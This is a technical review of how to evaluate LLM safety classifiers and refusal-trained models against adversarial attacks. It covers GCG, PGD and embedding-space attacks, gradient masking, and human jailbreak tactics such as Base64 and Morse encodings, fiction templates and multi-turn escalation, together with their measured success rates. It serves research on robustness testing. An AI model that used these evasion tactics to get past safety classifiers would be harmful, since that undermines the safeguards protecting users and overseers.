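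An intermediate radius might contain some useful synonyms without causing this conflict. For BERT-tiny, a radius of 0.106 reaches the nearest neighbour of about half the tokens. For a classifier to be fully robust at that radius, any two words whose swap turns a harmless prompt into a harmful one must have embeddings more than 0.212 apart. This is difficult to achieve because embeddings reflect how words are used, and words with opposite meanings often appear in the same sentences, as "start" and "stop" can in "how do I ___ a fire".

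### Text of a different length

The ball around a prompt leaves out most rewordings, however large ε is, because they change the number of tokens. For example, the ball around a ten-token prompt contains only inputs of ten embeddings, so a prompt with an extra word is outside it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that even changing characters is likely to produce a different number of tokens, since a misspelled word may split into several pieces.

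A tester could pad every prompt to the same length with a blank token. But the ball would then have to be large enough to reach from the blank token's embedding to those of ordinary words, which brings back the earlier problem with a large ball.

GCG avoids the length problem by allowing the suffix to contain any tokens at all. With BERT-tiny's vocabulary, a suffix of 20 tokens has more than 10⁸⁹ possible values, and each of them is text. But GCG leaves the original request unchanged and only adds to it, so its perturbation set contains no rewordings of the request itself. The sets compare as follows:

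| Attack | What it changes | Limit on the change | Can an ordinary user submit the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD on an image | Pixel values | ε per pixel | Yes, as an image |
| Embedding-space attack with a budget | Embeddings of the prompt's tokens | ε per token | Usually not |
| Embedding-space attack without a budget | Extra vectors after the prompt | Number of vectors | Usually not |
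| GCG | Tokens in a suffix | Number of tokens | Yes, as text |

### What embedding-space attacks are still good for

Embedding-space attacks are attractive for frequent testing because they take little computing time. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *FAST PROXIES FOR LLM ROBUSTNESS EVALUATION*, ran six text attacks on refusal-trained models, with 727 attack prompts for every harmful request. This took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics processor, while an embedding-space attack took about five. At those rates, testing 300 requests would take about six days with the text attacks and 25 minutes with the embedding-space attack. Beyer and colleagues call the embedding-space attack impractical for real-world attackers and propose it only as a proxy, since models that resist it may also tend to resist the slower attacks.

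An attack without a budget is also useful for checking the test itself. Xhonneux and colleagues ran one on all their models, including those they had trained to resist attacks, and it succeeded against every one. If it had failed, they would have had reason to suspect that the gradients used to guide the attack were unreliable.

Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it, requires a large number of attacks. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), generating text attacks often takes too much computation for this to be practical for language models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one training update took 3.2 seconds with embedding-space attacks and 1,568 seconds with a method based on GCG, although the GCG method used batches four times as large.

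Training on one set of attacks may improve a model's behaviour outside that set, even though the containment argument limits what a robustness score proves. Models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained this way resisted several text attacks better, though *MIXAT* (2025) found that other attacks still succeeded. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of the benefit, based on a much simplified model.

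Embedding-space attacks are a threat in their own right for models whose weights are public. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that anyone who runs a model on their own computer can feed it any vectors they like, and that once the model has begun to agree to a request, it tends to continue. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised a separate attack for each harmful request, the attack succeeded at some point during the optimisation on 99.4% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. They counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count, but a separate toxicity measure also rose for most of the models.

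The models tested include Llama Guard, a safety classifier. However, the attack tried to make the models answer harmful requests affirmatively, so the result is about what Llama Guard will write, not whether it labels text correctly. Someone running the whole system at home would gain little from an embedding-space attack on the labels, because they can switch the classifier off. Such attacks mainly threaten the refusal training inside the language model, which is harder to remove.

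### Llama Guard 3 Vision: PGD on images and GCG on text

Llama Guard 3 Vision is a version of Llama Guard for conversations in which the user's prompt may include an image and the assistant's reply is always text. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) attacked the classifier with PGD on the images and GCG on the text, using full access to its weights to try to make it answer "safe".

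The PGD and GCG tests each used a different set of 100 harmful conversations and ran for up to 100 steps. The PGD prompts included an image, and the GCG prompts did not. The L∞ budgets for PGD were 8, 128 and 255 of the 255 brightness levels. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of items the classifier caught without an attack but missed under one.

| Attack | Classifier judges | Attack changes | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Caught items lost to the attack |
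| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 8/255 | Prompt | Image in prompt | 21% | 70% | 62% |
| PGD, 128/255 | Prompt | Image in prompt | 21% | 82% | 77% |
| PGD, 8/255 | Reply | Image in prompt | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| PGD, 128/255 | Reply | Image in prompt | 6% | 27% | 22% |
| GCG | Prompt | Suffix on prompt | 4% | 72% | 71% |
| GCG | Reply | Suffix on prompt | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| GCG | Reply | Suffix on reply | 16% | 75% | 70% |

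A budget of 255/255, which allows any image at all, gave the same miss rates as 128/255.

The main contrast in these results is in what the attacks could change. Both the image and text attacks defeated the classifier on most items when they could change the content it was judging, and on roughly a fifth when they could change only the prompt while it judged the reply. Text's discrete tokens gave little protection. GCG got 71% of the caught prompts through with only 64 candidates per step, and most of its successful runs needed fewer than 50 steps. We can't tell from these figures whether the classifier is weaker on images or on text, because the conversations differed and there is no common scale for a pixel budget and a suffix.

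The highest success rate against reply classification is also the hardest to achieve in practice. To add a suffix to the reply, an attacker would have to make the chat model end a harmful answer with an exact string of tokens. Chi and colleagues could see the harmful reply when they optimised the suffix, but a real attacker may never see a reply that the filter has blocked. Chi and colleagues recommend classifying both prompts and replies. Against GCG, they also suggest a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, though they expect more sophisticated attacks to get around it.

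At the larger image budgets, some of the "safe" labels may be correct. If a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of a weapon, the harm is in the picture, and a budget of 128/255 can turn the picture plain grey. At 8/255 the picture looks much the same, so the rise from 21% to 70% is better evidence of a flaw.

Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound on the classifier's vulnerability in practice, because real attackers know less than the attackers in their tests. That bound doesn't cover a person who rewords the request, since the PGD and GCG attacks didn't include any rewordings.

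Even for PGD, the 70% may be too low because the steps were so large. Each step moved a pixel by 0.1, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the budgets suggest, the box at 8/255 is only 0.063 wide. A single step would then carry a pixel across the whole box, and the projection would put it back on the edge. The attack would therefore have tried almost only the corners of the box, and smaller steps might have found more images that fool the classifier.

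## When a low success rate means that the attack failed to search

PGD can fail because its steps are too large, even when the classifier's gradient is useful. Other classifiers have useless gradients, so PGD fails at any step size even though inputs that fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It raises a classifier's robustness score without making it any safer from people, who don't use gradients to write jailbreaks.

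### How a confident classifier loses its gradient

The three-input classifier from earlier can show this. It gave the input (1, 0.5, 2) a score of 1.5, and FGSM fooled it at ε = 0.5. If we treat this score as the logit for "harmful" and multiply the weights and the offset by 40/3, the logit rises to 20. Every label stays the same and the decision boundary is still 0.429 away from the input in L∞ distance, so the same perturbations still fool the classifier.

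FGSM follows the gradient of the loss. For a logit z and the correct label "harmful", the loss and its slope are

L = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and dL/dz = −1/(1 + eᶻ)

At z = 20 the slope is about −2×10⁻⁹. The smallest positive number in 16-bit floating point is about 6×10⁻⁸, so the slope rounds to zero. The gradient with respect to the input is this slope times the gradient of the logit, so every entry is zero. FGSM then adds ε times the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original input, so a tester would record the classifier as robust at ε = 0.5.

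Switching to another number format doesn't always help. The 32-bit format and bfloat16, another 16-bit format, can both store 2×10⁻⁹. But if the software computes the slope as the probability minus 1, the result is still zero, because both formats round the probability to exactly 1.

PGD doesn't move from the original input either. Random restarts would fix this here, because about 40% of the points in the box have logits below 17.3, where the slope doesn't round to zero. In a classifier with thousands of inputs, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so restarts help less.

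DeepFool avoids this failure because it differentiates the logit, not the loss. Its L∞ distance is the logit divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, so the factor of 40/3 cancels and the distance is still 0.429. But if a tester gives DeepFool the probability instead of the logit, the slope rounds to zero again and the formula divides by zero.

This happened with defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers. Its developers divided the network's logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not when they used the network afterwards. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that this shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and, on one network, raised the average share of input features that attackers had to change from 1.55% to 14.08%.

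Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits again, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and fooled the network on 96.4% of images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) traced the problem to rounding. At a temperature of 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and the gradients rounded to zero even in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepFool failed too, because it used the probabilities. The paper's three new attacks used the logits and succeeded every time. An older attack also used the logits but failed, because it treated all logit changes as equally important, even those that barely affected the probabilities.

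In the original tests, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 cut attack success on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%. With one of the three new attacks, temperature had almost no correlation with the size of the change needed to fool the network (−0.05). FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits had been scaled back down, and this result remains unexplained.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

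Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of masking that result from a defence's design. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated or because of numerical problems such as the rounding above. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in. The gradient is then a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

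"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" gives a remedy for each problem. For a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of the step that breaks it. For a stochastic gradient, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For a vanishing or exploding gradient, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, so that the gradient no longer passes through the repeated computation.

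Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. Four of the seven show the size of the errors:

| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
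| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds likely | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

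The attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.031, except those on the input transformations, which had an L2 budget. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy near 50% at the L∞ budget, and adding thermometer encoding lowered that accuracy. The two defences whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce both used adversarial training.

### Checks that expose a failed search

Several checks can reveal masking even if its cause is unknown. They work because some attacks must succeed at least as often as others if both search properly.

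An attack's success rate should rise with ε and reach 100% when ε is unlimited, because a larger box contains every input in a smaller one, and an unlimited box contains images that really belong to another class. If the success rate falls short of this, that may only mean the attack is weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM can leave some images correctly classified even at a very large ε. In the earlier example with the curved score, FGSM succeeded at an ε of 0.3 but failed at 0.5.

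This check can mislead when the target is a safety classifier. In the Llama Guard 3 Vision test, PGD could turn the image into any other image, and the classifier still caught 18% of prompts. The search may have failed, or the text of those prompts may have been harmful enough on its own for the classifier to catch them. Likewise, a perfect text classifier would catch a harmful request with any suffix that left the request intact. A tester can instead let the attack overwrite the whole prompt. The possible prompts then include harmless ones that the classifier passes, so an attack that can't find one is not searching properly.

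An iterated attack such as PGD should beat a single-step attack such as FGSM, because it can correct its course after each step. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original search had not finished. They advise against using FGSM alone, since a weak form of adversarial training can defeat it by masking gradients.

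A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack that searches the same set of inputs, because it can also use the model's weights. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, the developers' white-box attack failed this check. Accuracy was 80% under that attack and 67% under examples made on a different model. Random sampling is a cruder check. If 100,000 random points include an input that fools the model and PGD found none, the PGD search was inadequate.

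Passing every check doesn't prove that a search was thorough. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy their whole list. They put more weight on adaptive attacks, in which the tester asks why existing attacks might fail against the defence and designs one to overcome those problems.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack builds some of these checks into an automatic test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein chose four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons:

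- A version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and returns to the best point found so far.
- The same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The scale-free loss addresses the rounding problem. For logits z and correct label y, it is

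−(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest)

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio or the predicted labels. One defence had an accuracy of 89.48% under a version of PGD that used the ordinary loss, and 0% under a version that used a targeted form of this ratio. The defence's own paper had reported 31.4%.

Results on another model show why the set includes an attack without gradients. The model's accuracy was 79.28% before any attack, and FAB did not lower it at all. The two versions of PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. A tester with only the white-box results would have overestimated the model's robustness by at least 12 percentage points. FAB uses the logits instead of the loss, so avoiding the loss evidently doesn't overcome every kind of masking.

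Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images per model and calls it a popular benchmark. But Croce and Hein propose it only as a minimum test, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows why. The developers of Sabre, an image defence, had tested it with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and other attacks, yet correcting one line of its code was enough to break it. When asked about testing with random noise, they replied that their threat model included only gradient-based attacks. That threat model defines attackers by their method, so it would exclude someone who found by luck the same image that a gradient-based attack produces.

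AutoAttack doesn't work on a text safety classifier without changes. Its gradient attacks need inputs that can change continuously, and its scale-free loss needs at least three logits, but a classifier with separate "safe" and "unsafe" outputs has only two. The difference between those two logits can replace that loss, because its gradient stays useful however confident the classifier is.

### The same problem in language models

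An attack on a language model can fail because of a misplaced space. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) measured several such effects on refusal-trained chat models, but not on separate safety classifiers. Most of its experiments used GCG to make the model begin its reply with a chosen phrase.

Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token that disappears when the software turns tokens into text. If the attacker's target phrase omits this token, GCG has to push the model away from a token to which it assigns a high probability, and this uses up much of the search. On 100 harmful requests, GCG succeeded on 91% with the token in place and 63% without it. The model was the same in both cases, so a tester who omitted the token would have overestimated its robustness by 28 percentage points.

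Smaller choices also affected the success rate. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable variations in the chat template (the markup around each message), the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision. Leaving out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, cut the rate to 47%. With only 100 requests, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

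A search can fail because of its target phrase. Most such attacks aim for a reply that starts with "Sure, here", so a model that tends to agree in other words looks more robust than it is. Beyer and colleagues measured how strongly models resisted starting their reply this way when given a harmless request for a blog post. Several safety-trained models resisted extremely strongly, probably because their training data had contained similar phrases. One model trained against GCG was also fairly robust to other attacks that used the target phrases, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt.

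This problem largely disappears for a safety classifier because the target is simpler, the label "safe", but the whitespace problem remains. If a classifier starts its answer with a blank token, an attack that optimizes for "safe" as the first token targets the wrong position.

Step budgets affect text attacks more than image attacks because each step takes so much computation. Beyer and colleagues found that most papers report success at a single budget, so readers can't tell whether the rate was still rising when the attack stopped. A defence that only slows the search can then look like one that removes the inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues argue that one defence is not more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

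The rules for when to stop an attack and what to count as a success can make the measured success rate too low or too high. Some testers optimise a prompt and try only the final version, so they can miss an earlier version that worked. Others judge the reply at every step and count any success, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, and its errors are independent, it has about a 92% chance of making at least one such error in 250 harmless replies. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking apparent successes by hand.

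Even when an attack searches perfectly, a small prompt set leaves its true success rate uncertain. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some studies have used as few as 40 prompts. With no successes in 40, the same method gives an upper limit of about 9%. That limit accounts only for chance in which prompts the tester drew, not for the search missing inputs that would have fooled the classifier.

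Testers can check a text attack by giving it a problem with a known solution. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) first uses brute force to find prompts that make a model produce a rare string, then runs the attack over the same set of prompts. Because a solution exists, any failure means that the attack missed it.

### When a person succeeds and the attack did not

Human jailbreaks can also reveal a failed search, if the tester checks whether each one belongs to the set that the attack searched. Suppose that GCG, allowed any suffix of 20 tokens, fails to get a harmful request past a classifier. If a person then succeeds by appending 20 tokens of ordinary English to the same request, GCG could have found that prompt but didn't. The tester should fix the attack and distrust its other failures. If the person instead succeeds by rewording the request, more steps or restarts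 would not have helped GCG, because the prompt was outside its set. That set was too narrow to support a claim about reworded requests.

Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction for published defences. An attack outside a defence's stated limits may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute its developers' claim. When an embedding-space test has a small budget, nearly every successful human-written jailbreak falls outside the tested set.

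## Why human-written jailbreaks fall outside the tested set

A gradient-based attack and a person can start from the same harmful request, but they search different sets of inputs. *MIXAT* gives the sets in symbols. For a request x, an embedding-space attack with a budget searches the ball

B(x, ε) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

GCG leaves the request unchanged and searches for a fixed number of tokens to add after it, drawn from the whole vocabulary. Attacks that reword the request search all its possible rephrasings.

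A program can check whether an input is in the ball by measuring a distance, and whether it is in GCG's set by comparing its opening tokens with x. No such check exists for R(x), because whether one text rephrases another depends on what they both mean. This makes R(x) hard to search thoroughly and, for now, impossible to certify. Even R(x) doesn't cover everything people do, since they can also spread a request over several messages.

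Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks also differ from classic adversarial examples in that people can usually read a jailbreak and see what it is meant to do, and can often write one with no particular request in mind. A jailbreak template from a web forum has a gap where anyone can paste any request, whereas FGSM computes a new change for each image.

### Seven tactics

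Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts. Experienced professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find flaws, wrote the prompts through a chat window, often against defences that automated attacks had rarely beaten. The targets were chat models with no separate safety classifier.

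The red-teamers labelled each conversation with its main tactic, using a taxonomy that had grown out of dozens of commercial projects. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, give the number of conversations under each label:

| Tactic | What the person does | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obfuscation | Buries the harmful content among harmless symbols, synonyms, questions or data | 156 |
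| Direct Request | Asks for the harmful thing outright | 146 |
| Hidden Intention Streamline | Sends messages that look harmless one by one but add up to a harmful request | 109 |
| Request Framing | Puts the request in a setting that makes agreement likelier, such as fiction or an emergency | 68 |
| Injection | Includes a specific input meant to produce a particular outcome in the reply | 32 |
| Output Format | Asks for the answer in a particular style or format | 23 |
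| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement | 3 |

The counts include only successful attacks on a few defences, and many conversations mixed several tactics, so the counts are weak evidence of which tactics people try most often elsewhere.

Some human-written jailbreaks are inside the tested sets. Every embedding-space test includes a direct request sent as a single message, because that is the input at the centre of the ball, where δ = 0. But about 92% of the successful conversations on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, took more than one turn, so many of the 146 direct requests must have been part of longer exchanges. GCG's set includes an injection that a person types after an unchanged request, if the injection has the right number of tokens. The other tactics generally change the request's wording, put text before it or split it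 across messages. GCG's set excludes all of these, and a ball of the usual size rarely contains any text other than the original request.

### Three kinds of error

A harmful text can get past a classifier because the decision boundary runs too close to an input that the classifier labels correctly. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all search for these boundary errors.

A coverage error occurs when the training data contained nothing like the input. Wei and colleagues named the equivalent in chat models "mismatched generalization". A model learns to read and write from a large, varied collection of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so its general abilities extend to some inputs where its safety training fails.

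A clear example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of 2023, had probably learned to read Base64 from the web, but their safety training probably contained no harmful requests written in it. Both models answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls this weakness overfitting to attack patterns seen in training, and hypothesises that attack methods a model resists individually may succeed when combined.

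Wei and colleagues used this idea and a second one to design new attacks, which succeeded on all 32 requests in a set adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. This shows that the ideas are useful for finding jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence about why the jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the account as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood.

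The second idea was "competing objectives", in which a prompt sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. This should matter less for a separate safety classifier, which only returns a label and isn't meant to help the user. Mismatched generalization may matter more, because the classifier is often smaller than the model it protects. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model itself, since attackers can otherwise use model abilities that the safeguard lacks.

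The Base64 version of a request shares almost no tokens with the original, so a classifier could be robust at every radius a tester would reasonably use and still miss the encoded request.

In a context error, each message is harmless alone, and the harm appears only when the messages are read together. Suppose a classifier scores one message at a time and blocks at 0.5, and four messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. All four "harmless" labels may be correct even though the conversation extracts something harmful. The error occurs because the classifier scores each message without the others, so greater robustness around each message would only make the "harmless" labels harder to change.

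A gradient-based test suite mainly finds boundary errors, because each attack starts from a known harmful input and stays near it. GCG may also expose a coverage error, because its suffixes are strings of unrelated tokens that are unlikely to appear in training data, but only for that kind of text. Running PGD on whole conversations would find boundary errors near those conversations, so it would cover jailbreaks that hide their purpose across several turns only if the tester included such conversations in the data.

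### Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over?

Training against one kind of attack might still protect a model against others. *MIXAT* has the best test of this, though on chat models and not on safety classifiers. It compares versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, whose developers had trained them against different attacks:

- R2D2 trained on suffixes from GCG.
- PAP-AT trained on paraphrases that another language model wrote, using 40 strategies of persuasion.
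- CAT trained on changes to the embeddings within an L2 ball.
- MixAT made such changes to the embeddings of paraphrases as well as those of plain requests.

The test used 40 HarmBench requests. The human-written jailbreaks were static templates that nobody adapted to the model under attack. The last column gives the share of requests each version answered from a set of 250 harmless ones designed to catch models that refuse too much.

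| Version | GCG | Human templates | Paraphrases | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Zephyr | 85% | 100% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 45% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| PAP-AT | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 0% | 25% | 55% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

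A developer who tested R2D2 only with GCG would have reported an attack success rate of 0%, but templates copied from the internet succeeded on 45% of the same requests. With 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% figure is about 30% to 60%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. PAP-AT resisted almost all of the paraphrases it had trained on, but GCG succeeded against it more than half the time.

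CAT's results give some evidence that robustness in embedding space extends to human-written jailbreaks. None of the 40 template attacks succeeded, even though a template is far outside the ball of embedding perturbations that CAT trained on. One possible reason is that a template usually contains the request word for word, so a model that has learned to recognise the request can still do so. PAIR, which rewrites the request, succeeded on 55% of requests.

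CAT's general tendency to refuse may also be part of the reason, since it answered only half of the harmless requests. It can't be the whole reason, because R2D2 answered even fewer and the templates still worked on it.

The 55% is a rough figure. When *MIXAT* ran PAIR three times against another copy of CAT, released by its developers, the success rates were 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. A run with 240 requests gave 20.8%. But PAIR also succeeded far more often than the human templates against CAT versions of five other base models. Its success rates were 65% to 80%, while the templates' were 5% or less on four of the models and 32.5% on the other. On Llama 3 8B, CAT training cut the templates' success rate from 82.5% to 5% but barely changed PAIR's, which went from 67.5% to 70%.

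R2D2's low PAIR score also depended on the requests. On 40 harmful requests from a different dataset, PAIR's success rose from 7.5% to 87.5%. Resistance to even one specific attack may therefore not carry over to a different set of requests.

MixAT did best because its training covered more kinds of input. It resisted most human-written templates without having trained on any. On Mistral-7B, another base model, at least one attack still succeeded for 52.5% of requests.

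### Fifteen safety classifiers against human wording and GCG

The closest comparison for safety classifiers themselves is *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, by Bassani and Sanchez (2025). They tested 13 classifiers and two ways of prompting Mistral, a general-purpose model, to do the same job. They used 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones, all in English.

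Two of the tests used human writing. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote each unsafe request by hand in veiled language, such as euphemism and metaphor, because automatic methods often changed its meaning. They also put every request into 84 jailbreak templates that other researchers had collected from online sources. For the gradient-based test, they ran GCG against each classifier with suffixes of one, two and four tokens. Four of the classifiers show how much the results varied:

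| Classifier | Misses, unchanged | Misses, veiled wording | Misses, templates (average) | Misses, GCG with 1 token | Misses, GCG with 4 tokens | Safe requests flagged inside templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% | 10% | 54% | 100% | 8% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 39% | 0% | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 3% | 0% | 41% | 100% | 22% |
| Shield Gemma 9B | 28% | 49% | 29% | 61% | 97% | 7% |

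MD-Judge appears fragile under GCG, but it caught every unsafe request in every template. It also flagged 89% of the safe requests in those templates, so it was probably recognising the templates and relying little on the requests themselves. The average also understates what a persistent attacker can do. An attacker who could try all 84 templates on each request would get every request past nine of the 15 classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 8B.

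The study comes close to the kind that predictive validity requires, and its published miss rates give these rank correlations across the 15 classifiers:

| Predictor | Correlation with misses on veiled wording | Correlation with misses on templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses on unchanged requests | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Misses under GCG, 1 token | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Misses under GCG, 2 tokens | 0.31 | 0.41 |
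| Misses under GCG, 4 tokens | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The one-token attack gave some information about how the classifiers would rank on human-written jailbreaks, but the number of plain requests each classifier missed without any attack was a better predictor. Longer suffixes made GCG a worse predictor, partly because the four-token attack beat every classifier on at least 81 of 100 requests, leaving little difference between their scores. The two-token miss rates ranged from 40% to 100% and still predicted poorly. One reason is that Granite Guardian 3 2B missed 98% of requests under that attack but only 3% in veiled wording.

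These correlations are rough. With 15 classifiers, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Ten of the 15 come from two model families, so they are not independent. Every test also reused the same 100 requests. A classifier that misses a plain request will often miss it when it is disguised too, which raises all the correlations, probably most for the unattacked baseline.

Miss rates under the one-token GCG attack did not accurately predict how often veiled wording would fool the classifiers. They were too high for some classifiers and too low for five. Mistral with MD-Judge's prompt, for example, missed 15% under GCG and 36% with veiled wording.

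Other parts of the study clearly show coverage errors. Bassani and Sanchez translated the requests into three simple codes, including Morse. When the attacker could choose the best code for each request, 12 of the 15 classifiers missed all 100 unsafe requests. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every unsafe request in Morse, but it also flagged every safe one, so it seems to have reacted to the code itself.

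A classifier's score on one version of a tactic can also be a poor predictor of its score on another. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every request that used DeepInception, a published template that nests a request inside layers of fiction. After Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the classifier missed between 55% and 98% of requests, depending on the fictional scene.

Bassani and Sanchez warn against reading their good results as evidence of general robustness, because their unsafe requests were unusually blatant.

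### When the harm is spread over a conversation

Sheta and colleagues tested detectors on the 537 human conversations from Li and colleagues. Their main detector, GradSafe, adds a word of agreement such as "Sure" to the user's text, computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to some of its weights, and compares this with the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The study tests whether a method that works on single prompts still works on conversations. Because GradSafe is a defence, the study doesn't test whether gradient-based attacks predict how well classifiers resist human-written jailbreaks.

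Sheta and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. When GradSafe read three user messages at a time, its AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model. Against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, with lengths matched to the attacks, its AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 9% of the model-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak material, which the researchers left in because real traffic contains it too.

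GradSafe did worse when it scored all the user's messages as one text (AUC 0.74) than when it scored each message separately and took the highest score (AUC 0.81). Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. The message-by-message version caught 51% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, every version performed close to chance, and the one that scored everything together did best.

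Context errors alone don't explain the results by tactic. When GradSafe scored each message separately, its AUC was 0.90 for both Injection and Request Framing, 0.80 for Hidden Intention Streamline and 0.76 for Direct Request. If the hidden-intention attacks had consisted entirely of innocent messages, the AUC should have been near 0.5, so many of the people who wrote them evidently typed something suspicious at some point.

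Crescendo, an automated attack, came closer to a pure context error. It uses a language model to ask innocuous questions first and then escalate gradually. On the 149 conversations in which Crescendo succeeded, GradSafe's AUC was 0.50 when it scored one message at a time and 0.31 when it scored three at a time. With three messages, it tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues note that the harmful content typically appeared in the target model's replies, which GradSafe does not process.

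Llama Guard 3, given the same three-message windows, had an AUC of 0.45 on the human conversations and 0.15 on Crescendo. These figures understate its performance in normal use, because Sheta and colleagues withheld the model's replies to keep the comparison equal. But the classifier also doesn't see the replies when a developer uses it only to screen user messages before they reach the model.

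## When white-box attacks overstate the danger

A gradient-based attack can also make a classifier look weaker than it is against people. A developer who relied only on GCG would probably have rejected Granite Guardian 3 2B, even though it caught nearly all the veiled requests in Bassani and Sanchez's tests.

### A judge that resists wrappers but not GCG

Most jailbreak studies use a program to judge the model's replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's judge, a classifier with public weights. Given a harmful request and a model's reply, it outputs "Yes" if the reply carries out the request. On 596 replies that people had already labelled, it flagged 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful.

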